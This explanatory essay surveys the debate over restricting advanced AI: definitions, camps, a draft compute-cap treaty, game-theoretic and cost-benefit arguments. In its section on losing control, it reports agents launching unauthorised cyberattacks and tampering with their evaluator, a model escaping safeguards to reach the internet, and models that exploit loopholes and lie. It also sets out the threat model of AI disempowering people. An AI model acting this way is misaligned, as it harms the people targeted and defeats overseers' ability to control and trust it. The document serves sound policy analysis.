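# AI restrictionism: the case for tight limits on advanced AI, and the case against it

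## What restrictionism means and who is called a restrictionist

Restrictionism, in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), is the view that advanced systems should be restricted by default, so that anyone who wants to build, release or use one has to earn permission first. The opposite default is called "permissionless innovation": people may build what they like, and the law deals with harms once they appear. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) counts it among the ideals of the technology libertarians in President Trump's coalition. Few people hold either position in its pure form, and many on both sides accept that AI carries some risk, but they disagree about who has to make their case first.

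The default in almost any proposal is what happens if the authorities do nothing. Under licensing, a developer needs official approval before going ahead, so the model stays in the laboratory until officials act. A law that only empowers officials to stop a dangerous product lets the developer release it unless they intervene. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, circulated a draft federal bill of this weaker kind. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes its head of federal affairs, who explained that the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. The bill would regulate AI, but a developer could release such a model unless the government went to court and won. Zvi, who wants much firmer limits, found the draft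 unacceptable.

### What a restriction can cover

Most proposals aim at frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Training one takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. The bluntest rule on training is a moratorium, a halt for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made the best-known request for one in a March 2023 open letter, which called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The letter drew over 30,000 signatories, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023).

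Limits on training tend to lead to limits on research. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, explains why. A compute threshold controls only training runs above a certain size, so a far more efficient method would let developers build dangerous systems below it. A government that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would therefore probably need some restrictions on research. One approach in the paper is to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a strict version. It would restrict work on more powerful or much cheaper general training methods and the design of better AI chips, but allow research that neither brings superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans in every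 domain) materially closer nor undermines verification.

Governments can also restrict AI hardware. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data-centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

Once a model is finished, its developer can publish the trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, which is called an open-weight model. Releasing the weights is the only step in the chain that no later rule can undo, and even some supporters of openness hesitate to do it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that broad access is the real safeguard, yet he has signalled that his company may not openly release its most powerful future models, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are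 deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can still limit who uses the model and for what. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, highlighted one such limit in Anthropic's documentation for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had made them less effective at helping anyone build frontier language models, because recent models can speed up their own development. Willison's complaint, as the title suggests, is that a user might not notice.

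### A label from outside

In American politics, a restrictionist is usually someone who wants less immigration, though the word is also used in trade disputes. Hardly anyone in the AI debate calls themselves a restrictionist, and English-speaking critics generally use ruder words. In one documented use of an equivalent term, a columnist for the Czech outlet Lidovky.cz complained in June 2026 that no field thrives as well as *omezovatelství* and *zakazovatelství*, roughly "restrictionism" and "prohibitionism". The columnist wrote that people failed to ban the railway and the motor car in the nineteenth century, but later stifled nuclear power and grounded the supersonic airliner, and that AI faced opposition before it was even established.

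The column responded to a United States government directive that barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5, after which Anthropic withdrew the model everywhere. It groups this national-security order with the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton and with decades of opposition to nuclear power, though the three share no premise. The column is good evidence that the word works as a jibe, but it gives little evidence of a movement. Its writer, a self-described notorious techno-optimist, ends by granting that this time there are plenty of reasons to be afraid.

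### Neighbouring ideas

Regulation is a much wider category than restrictionism. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, distinguished "AI regulation optimists", who think government can devise good rules for AI, from "skeptics", who expect rules to smother competition. Many of the optimists are enthusiastic about the technology. Restrictionists need some of that optimism about government, since somebody has to run the permission system, but people can share it without being restrictionists. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, for example, have a bill that would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by a system could sue. A developer wouldn't need permission under that bill to build a system, but could be sued if it caused harm. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, wrote that an unregulated electricity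 market would kill people, yet nobody calls the supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers".

The precautionary principle is closer to restrictionism because it supplies one argument for restriction. Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, traces its formal version to a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. They showed that even a risk-neutral society, which considers only expected gains and losses, should lean towards caution because caution keeps later choices open. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck added in 1994 that waiting also has disadvantages.

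A toy calculation shows how the two points fit together. Suppose delaying a model's release by a year means forgoing a benefit *b*. With probability *p* the model is disastrous and causes an irreversible loss *L*, and with probability *q* the year of waiting would expose the danger in time. Delay is worthwhile if *q* × *p* × *L* is greater than *b*. Suppose the benefit is 10, the chance of disaster is 2% and the loss is 1,000. If waiting is certain to expose the danger, it saves 20 in expectation, so the society should wait. If waiting has only a 40% chance of exposing it, the expected saving drops to 8 and the society should release the model now. Rinehart thinks advocates of precaution routinely underestimate *b*. But much of the argument over AI is about *q*, or whether anybody would learn anything useful during a pause. People can also want restriction for reasons outside this calculation,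 for instance because they think AI gives too much power to a few owners.

Restrictionists are often compared to Luddites, usually in a way that is unfair to both. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* describes the historical Luddites as skilled craftsmen who smashed weaving machines because a few owners were using them to extract wealth and consolidate control. They objected to the terms on which the machines were used, whereas someone who fears extinction would want the same limits on a dangerous system even if the workers owned it. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, an essay motivated by concern about extinction, warns against an alliance for this reason. It argues that rules today's neo-Luddites favour, such as arbitrary restrictions on data, would improve safety only by coincidence, and that a bad regulatory regime could be hard to undo.

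AI safety research is technical work that people can do with or without limits on development. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities that safe development requires: developing new capabilities safely ("safety progress"), tracking and forecasting the danger ("risk evaluation"), and holding development back when safety requires it ("capability restraint"). Restrictionism concerns only capability restraint. Many safety researchers, including Carlsmith, work at companies that are building frontier models as fast as their rivals.

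### Four test cases

In September 2025 California's governor signed a law that makes AI firms report safety incidents within 15 days or face penalties of up to $1m. New York followed three months later with faster deadlines and larger fines. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* adds that both laws would have been bolder without opposition from groups such as Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Industry opposition does not make a law restrictionist, and these two disclosure laws fall well short of the test, because a company that files its reports can train and release whatever it likes.

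On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one system in two versions. According to Historical Imagination Lab's *Kto trzyma hamulec?*, Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5, with some of the limits on cybersecurity and biology removed, went only to selected partners. Anthropic thus refuses access to Mythos 5 by default. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on technology, objected within days that an AI company was dividing users into the "haves and the have-nots". The refusal applies only to Anthropic's own customers, however, and the security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), assumed that rival frontier models were at most a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year. A firm that vets its own users restricts access, but it becomes restrictionist in the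 political sense when it asks that everyone else do the same.

Chip export controls pass the test for restrictionism, because an exporter needs a licence before shipping and no chips ship if the licensing office does nothing. The government imposing them may still not be restrictionist. Trump has called AI's supposed risks to humanity a "hoax" and says America's aim is to beat China. A government with that aim can consistently refuse chips to a rival while urging its own laboratories on, because it objects to who holds the technology. The same administration issued the June directive on Fable 5, which was based on nationality. It seems best to call these policies restrictive towards particular holders, and to keep "restrictionist" for people who would apply the default at home too.

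*A local data-centre moratorium.* A county that halts construction does require permission for some of the infrastructure AI runs on. But residents tend to object to water use, a concern some AI safety advocates think is greatly exaggerated, and Understanding AI doubts that they will stay engaged once they have stopped the building next door. The moratorium is land-use politics rather than restrictionism, because its supporters get what they wanted even if the developer puts the same servers in the next county and trains the same model there. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill also proposes a moratorium, but it counts as restrictionist because it would apply across the country and last until Congress had legislated on AI itself.

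### What the rival words take for granted

Supporters of limits currently favour the term "pacing". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July 2026 titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the United States for tools to slow AI if needed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted the term in September for his proposal to slow capability gains until safety work catches up. The term implies that development will continue and that safety work can catch up. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, accepts neither idea. He told The Indian Express, in *The AI safety debate*, that regulation is not enough and called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development.

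The term "guardrails" implies even more strongly that AI development will continue, since a guardrail keeps traffic on a road people have already decided to use. Sundar Pichai of Google wants guardrails without any slowdown. "Human control" sounds hard to oppose, but the phrase doesn't specify which humans would have control. Satya Nadella of Microsoft uses it while warning that oversight must not end up with a handful of companies.

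The term "moratorium" can be confusing, because the "AI moratorium" fought over in Congress in 2025 was a halt to state laws on AI, and its supporters wanted less restriction.

The opponents' words mostly describe people. Calling someone a "doomer" recasts their warning about what might happen as a temperament, or as a belief that ruin is certain. In an early 2026 essay, Amodei told readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning both a belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. Zvi replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was using the word as a slur against people somewhat more worried than he was. Amodei's own critics apply the label to him too. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* calls Anthropic, his company, "the most doomery company in the industry".

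"Decel", short for decelerationist, came out of the same dispute as "e/acc", the effective accelerationists' name for themselves. Daily Maverick's *The new technology culture wars* introduced the two as fierce adversaries. Both labels describe positions on speed alone, so neither fits someone who wants fast medical AI and no open-weight frontier models. "Gatekeeper" is the most serious of the hostile terms because evidence could support it. The Dossier, in *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, grants that most of the people it attacks are sincere about the risk, but argues that they want to install themselves as a permanent class of controllers. "Safetyism", the charge that safety has become a value beyond all trade-offs, is another hostile term.

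### Do the stories shape the policy?

If each vocabulary carries assumptions, these may end up in law. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for such assumptions in three manifestos. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a global "off switch" for superintelligence, represented the fear of extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represented acceleration, and the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented the critics of present harms. They compared the texts on four dimensions: vision of the future, view of the social order, the role given to science and technology, and how far the outcome is treated as fixed.

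MIRI treats survival as the condition of any better future and looks to coordinated global control. Andreessen treats growth as the source of everything good and regulators as obstacles to it. DAIR wants technology that answers to marginalised communities, and it alone puts refusal at the centre, meaning that people may rightly decline to build a system at all. This matters for defining restrictionism because it shows that people can oppose building a system without appealing to the risk of extinction.

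Oldenburg and Papyshev's main claim is that all three texts are deterministic. Each presents the future as settled unless people adopt its remedy, which narrows the options governments consider. They see the same determinism in policy. For example, they argue that the 2023 US executive order equated scale with danger by using 10²⁶ computing operations as a regulatory trigger.

I̶t is hard to put much weight on this.

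Oldenburg and Papyshev use one text to represent each camp, and they call the result a snapshot. The texts are also different kinds of document, since one is an investor's blog post and another is a research institute's working principles. A more awkward problem is that manifestos tell readers the future depends on acting now, so the determinism all three share may come from the genre. Oldenburg and Papyshev also leave open how such ideas reach policymakers.

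Their remedy is to govern by observed results, by cataloguing incidents, running pilots and revising the rules. They raise the objection that a catastrophic AI failure might leave no second chance to revise anything. They answer that most failures so far have been observable and correctable, as near misses were in nuclear power, but leave open whether that comparison holds. A restrictionist would say that their whole argument depends on whether it does.

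Many critics of AI's present harms argue that talk of extinction distracts from bias, surveillance and exploitation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried respondents much more throughout. This is fairly strong evidence that talk of extinction does not distract the public. It is weaker evidence about legislators' time or funders' money, which are more limited than people's capacity for concern, and a few headlines are far less exposure than years of campaigning.

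### The camps in autumn 2026

Two labels no longer seem enough to describe the AI debate, as they did for some years. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, described a feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" among the supporters of regulation, with the accelerationists outside it. In May 2026, *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) called the collapse of the contest between accelerationists and doomers overdue. That September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning, and several chief executives then called for a slower pace. The table draws on maps of the debate published that month by The New York Times and by Texas Public Radio, in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, and adds each camp's position on the default.

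| Camp | Figures | Where it would make permission the default |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | David Krueger, Nate Soares of MIRI | Frontier training, everywhere |
| Pace | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI | Partly: limits on the rate of progress, with development continuing |
| Populists, left and right | Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon | Sanders: advanced development and data centres. Bannon: above all, China's access |
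| AI ethics | Timnit Gebru | Particular harmful systems and uses |
| AI as a normal technology | Those who reject both utopian and dystopian accounts | No general default of restriction |
| Speed up | Jensen Huang of Nvidia, David Sacks, Marc Andreessen | Nowhere at home |

The boundaries between these groups are unclear. Texas Public Radio separates "safetyists", who do the research and campaigning, from effective altruists, who mostly fund it, but lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner, among the effective altruists. OpenAI's chief executive says he wants to pace the development of frontier AI, while its president co-founded a fund that campaigns against supporters of regulation.

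The most bitter recent split is between people whom outsiders call by the same name. Around Anthropic's stock-market debut that autumn, Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety signed a "MisAnthropic Statement", which accused the company of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. The Dossier, which despises both sides, saw the quarrel as a contest over who gets to be in charge. The signatories have the more specific complaint that the company warns of the race while trying to win it.

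## The case for halting or slowing AI development

Nearly every argument for holding AI back needs some version of five premises:

1. AI much more capable than today's may come soon.
2. It could escape human control, with results that nobody could reverse.
3. Developers cannot yet verify in advance that such a system will be safe.
4. Governments can enforce a halt or a slowdown.
5. Delay costs less than the risk it removes.

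Most public disputes are about whether the danger is real. Carlsmith assumes it is, and thinks the hard questions are whether restraint would work and what damage it might do, especially between countries. People who accept all five premises can still want very different policies, depending on how confident they are in each one.

### Prohibition, restraint and pacing

Prohibition is the most demanding position. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If they are right, no one would benefit from winning the race to build it, because the winner would die too. Tens of thousands of people have signed the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which they could do without being nearly so certain of extinction. It calls for prohibiting superintelligence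 until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports doing so. The second condition would let the public block superintelligence even if it were shown to be safe. David Krueger's indefinite moratorium would restrict developers sooner, because it would begin immediately.

Conditional restraint is less demanding, because any halt would depend on what safety required. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) noticed a double standard among people who feared extinction. They were happy to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet thought it deluded to ask anyone to stop building dangerous ones. She had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was wise, but thought the first guess should be "probably". Her options included moving money away from large, poorly understood models, getting laboratories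 to agree in advance on when they would pause, and reducing the supply of computing power.

Carlsmith calls the central task "building the brakes", which means giving governments and companies the ability to stop if the evidence of danger gets stronger. A single company with a lead can "burn" it by using the spare months for safety work, but a lead of a few months allows a delay of only a few months. A longer delay requires every developer to take part, and for that he wants domestic law first. A company would have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and could not legally proceed until a neutral third party had certified it. He also disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to drop technical work and push for restraint instead.

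Pacing is the mildest position. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter now signed by 1,386 employees, called for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down, on the grounds that any company or country that did so alone would be at a competitive disadvantage. Two months later, Amodei (2026) called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

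Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps, described in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic would do without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones, though Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports his concern about verifying their compliance. A company can take only the first step alone, and that step would not directly slow development. The slowdown would come from the later agreements, which do not exist yet.

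By the end of November, Amodei was asking for measures much closer to Carlsmith's brakes. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, he wanted the government to have the power to halt development temporarily for safety reasons, and he urged Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

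In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objected to Amodei's strategy of setting an example of responsible practice at the frontier so that rivals copy it. He argued that this means racing to superintelligence to set the example, which draws everyone else into the race too. Other critics suspect that a slowdown suits the companies already in front. Even if that is why those companies support one, the five premises could still be true.

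### How soon much stronger AI might come

The argument for short timelines now relies on AI's growing role in AI research. If AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, each generation could speed up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Early signs of this were one of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* gives an example of research with little human input. In October 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks. The model proposed a design, received a score from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no person involved between rounds. Some of the results beat published circuits by a factor of ten or more.

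A sceptic can reply that this is the easiest kind of research to automate, because a program can score every attempt within moments, while no such program exists for judging which problems deserve attention. Forecasts also vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites median dates from 2028 to 2033 for the automation of AI research. The companies that report the fastest progress also sell the product, so they have a commercial interest in those reports.

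Restrictionists answer that they claim only that superintelligence may arrive soon. A government can prepare for it without believing it will arrive in 2028, just as it can build a levee without expecting a flood. This answer supports some policies better than others. If superintelligence is forty years away, a ban on superintelligence alone wouldn't block anything that anyone could build in the meantime, so being wrong about the date would do little harm. A cap on computing power would hold back ordinary models immediately, so the case for it depends on superintelligence being fairly close.

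### Losing control

Engineers train a modern AI system with an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights until the outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably read a goal from those weights or set one by hand. A system may therefore learn to score well in some way its developers never wanted, and the treaty's drafters point to current models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. From this they extrapolate that a far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal might disempower people to stop them building a competitor, or pursue something else entirely and leave no room for human survival.

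Supporters of restriction found more concrete evidence in the summer of 2026. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out unauthorised cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to The Indian Express. The company slowed its scaling for a time and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. In September one of its internal models got past security safeguards and reached the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. Anthropic announced in November that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, though Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the decision.

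Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks it doesn't matter to his argument whether the hacks came from an uncontrollable technology or from negligence, but it matters a great deal for this premise. If the cause was negligence, better-isolated test environments would fix most of the problem. The incidents are good evidence that agents will do harmful things nobody asked for, and that a leading laboratory failed to contain them. They are weaker evidence for permanent loss of control, because OpenAI could still switch its systems off.

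In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) raises what may be the best objection. He thinks the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so the odds aren't fixed in advance. Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

The drafters reply more specifically that careful practice improves through mistakes, and that the most important mistakes would come when AI is so capable that people could not recover from them. Some effects of AI development would also be hard to reverse even without a malevolent machine. Peter Barnett of MIRI points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model across many chips, and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that all of them are gone.

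Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about an event that has never happened, and averaging them does not make them measurements, but they make it hard to dismiss the worry as an invention of campaigners.

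### Testing before building

If developers could establish that a model was safe before they trained it, nobody would need a general halt. The treaty's drafters say they would rather limit models by what they can do, but they fall back on computing power because no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities. Developers can test a model after training, but if it turns out to be catastrophically dangerous, governments then have to control its use as well as its training. Use is far harder to police because, as Barnett notes, a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run.

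Critics cite GPT-2 as proof that laboratories exaggerate the dangers of their models. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version because it feared propaganda and spam, then released it about nine months later, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse". But this was also a failure to predict how a model would be used, and the next such failure could be to underestimate the danger.

A more serious objection is that safety research needs strong models to study. In one version, which Grace lists, safety work is most useful just before the dangerous system arrives, so the best plan is to get as close as possible and then stop. A related hope is that AI will do the research itself, faster than any human team could. The drafters answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust with it. Carlsmith is more hopeful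 about automated safety research and wants a great deal of it, but he points out that even automated researchers need time, which restraint would give them.

The objection does point to a difficulty with long halts. Under the draft, the halt would end once the field had, among other things, a record of several years of solving problems related to alignment, the task of giving AI the goals its developers intend. Researchers confined to small models might struggle to meet that condition. The draft allows its technical body to authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, which helps somewhat.

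Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which means stopping development, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. Rival countries would struggle to approve steps jointly without showing each other their algorithms. A treaty could leave approvals for later, but the question would soon become urgent if some development continued despite the halt.

### How the draft treaty would work

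The treaty that four MIRI researchers drafted in November 2025 is the most detailed attempt to show that governments could enforce a halt. Its members would agree not to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows which training run would produce such an AI, the treaty would cap the computation in any run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training.

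| Activity | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, sign-off by American and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |
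| A cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is over the treaty's cap, so its developers could not train it again. People could keep using the models they already have. The treaty sets the cap low because better methods get more capability out of the same computation every year.

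The limits on training and on chips work together. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. They would finish a permitted run of 10²² FLOP in about a week. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them two years without interruption, or about four at a more realistic half speed. A cheater would need many more chips, which are expensive, specialised and visible in the records of a few suppliers.

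The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, where new policy would need consensus and each member could veto the technical staff. In an emergency, the director of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but only for thirty days unless the Council agreed. Members would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would impose export controls and sanctions on countries outside the treaty, then use whatever other means they chose to disrupt a project. Barnett is blunter about this last resort, writing that extreme cases might call for military force.

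The faster methods improve, the sooner the cap would stop working. Historically, the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the authorities. Barnett cites some estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the four years to about fourteen months. This is the reason for the controls on research, which many scientists would find harder to accept than the controls on chips.

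*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions. Some are familiar, such as resident auditors, whistleblower rewards and interviews. Others would change researchers' working lives, such as monitoring software on work computers, review before publication, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher thinks the task is manageable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on this research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls that figure speculative.

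The finding most damaging to the scheme, also reported by Scher, is that about half the innovations behind two leading models came from experiments using less computing power than eight H100s provide. That is well below the level at which the treaty would require monitoring, and he knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so cheats would eventually need more chips, but some banned research would probably continue despite a halt. The drafters' claim that the treaty would be sufficient "if implemented today" seems too confident for a regime that must last decades.

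In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, described a pause of perhaps ten years to Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The proposal's appeal is that people could keep the AI they use while production of new training hardware stopped. It would still require a way to deal with the training chips already sold.

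### Would China comply?

The usual objection to all of this is that if American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, the same dangerous systems will arrive a little later, from a government that Americans trust less. MIRI's drafters partly agree. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that even a joint American and Chinese halt would fail within a couple of years if other countries carried on.

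Early reactions were discouraging. In September 2026 the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve Washington's hegemony. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, telling Nvidia's Jensen Huang on the phone in front of a conference audience that "whoever wins AI wins". An expert CNA consulted for *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

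Restrictionists reply that the treaty does not rely on trust. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START agreements even though they thoroughly distrusted each other. Carlsmith also thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

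In his example, two countries can each rush to build superintelligence or hold back. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it alone, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose a world led by your country is worth 1, a world led by the rival 0.5, a shared order 0.75 and extinction 0. If the rival holds back, your country does better by holding back too, which has an expected value of 0.675 (0.9 × 0.75), than by rushing, which has an expected value of 0.5 (0.5 × 1).

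If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Rushing too, with an even chance of finishing first, is worth 0.35, so rushing is the better choice. Mutual restraint and mutual rushing are both stable, and which one results depends largely on what each country expects the other to do. Politicians who announce that China will never cooperate may therefore make cooperation less likely.

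But a government does better to rush, even if its rival holds back, when it values a world led by the rival less than about a ninth as much as one it leads itself, and a shared order halfway between the two. Carlsmith also concedes that the model breaks down if one player doesn't believe in the danger, because that player will race regardless and would not want an agreement. Trump dismisses the danger as a hoax, so restrictionists have to persuade the American government first, and the objection about China often distracts from this.

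Grace thinks people overestimate how much explicit agreement coordination needs and how hard technology is to resist. Scientists in many countries have almost entirely avoided human cloning without a treaty, even though it might have made their countries more competitive. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because no government has believed that the first country to clone people would dominate the world.

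### The option to stop later

In August 2026 Barnett argued in *The Closing Window* that if governments wait for clear evidence before stopping AI development, they may by then have lost the ability to do so. He lists fifteen ways this could happen and sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse.

He classes four as reversible, all of them problems of politics or upkeep: companies lobbying against limits, states refusing inspections, governments failing to deter violations, and someone defeating the monitoring on chips. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. He considers the remaining five almost impossible to undo. People cannot unlearn a more efficient training method or an entirely new approach to AI, and nobody can reliably recall a catastrophically dangerous model once a developer has trained it, released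 its weights or let it copy itself freely.

Barnett's advice is much milder than the treaty. He advises governments to find out where AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, keep chip manufacturing in few places, demand information from developers and talk to China. These measures are meant to keep a halt possible, with little sacrifice, for a government that might want one later, though he says explicitly that none of them is itself a halt.

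This is probably the most persuasive part of the restrictionist case, since someone who puts the danger at 1% can accept it as readily as someone who puts it at 90%. But Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and an argument for acting early because the deadline is unknown applies equally well in any year. He also measures the loss of control against the kind of regime his own institute designed, which needs very high assurance. A few thousand missing chips would matter less to a government satisfied with reporting rules and legal liability.

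### What delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a long pause would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Grace's favourite evidence that societies can hold back valuable technology is American regulators' ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. Strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide during that time, so the ban also shows that restraint can last far too long.

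One way to compare these costs with the benefit is to say that restriction is worthwhile if

(*p* − *p*′)*V* > *cT* + *qL*.

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe without delay and *p*′ the chance with it, so the left side is how much of the value *V* delay can be expected to save. On the right, *c* is the value lost per year of delay, *T* is the number of years, *q* is the chance that the system of control turns into lasting tyranny, and *L* is the loss if it does.

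This example uses invented numbers and sets the value of the future at 1. Catastrophe would destroy all of that value, and lasting tyranny would destroy 0.8 of it. A five-year delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but each year of delay loses 0.1% of the future's value. The delay therefore preserves 0.02 and loses 0.005, a net gain of 0.015 before counting the risk of tyranny. If *q* is the chance that restriction leads to lasting tyranny, the case for restriction fails once *q* exceeds about 1.9% (0.015 / 0.8 = 0.01875).

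On these figures, the risk of tyranny matters more than the medical benefits that usually dominate the debate. Even if the delay itself did no harm, the case for it would fail at a *q* of 2.5%. It would fail at 1.25% for someone who thinks permanent oppression is worse than extinction and so sets *L* at 1.2.

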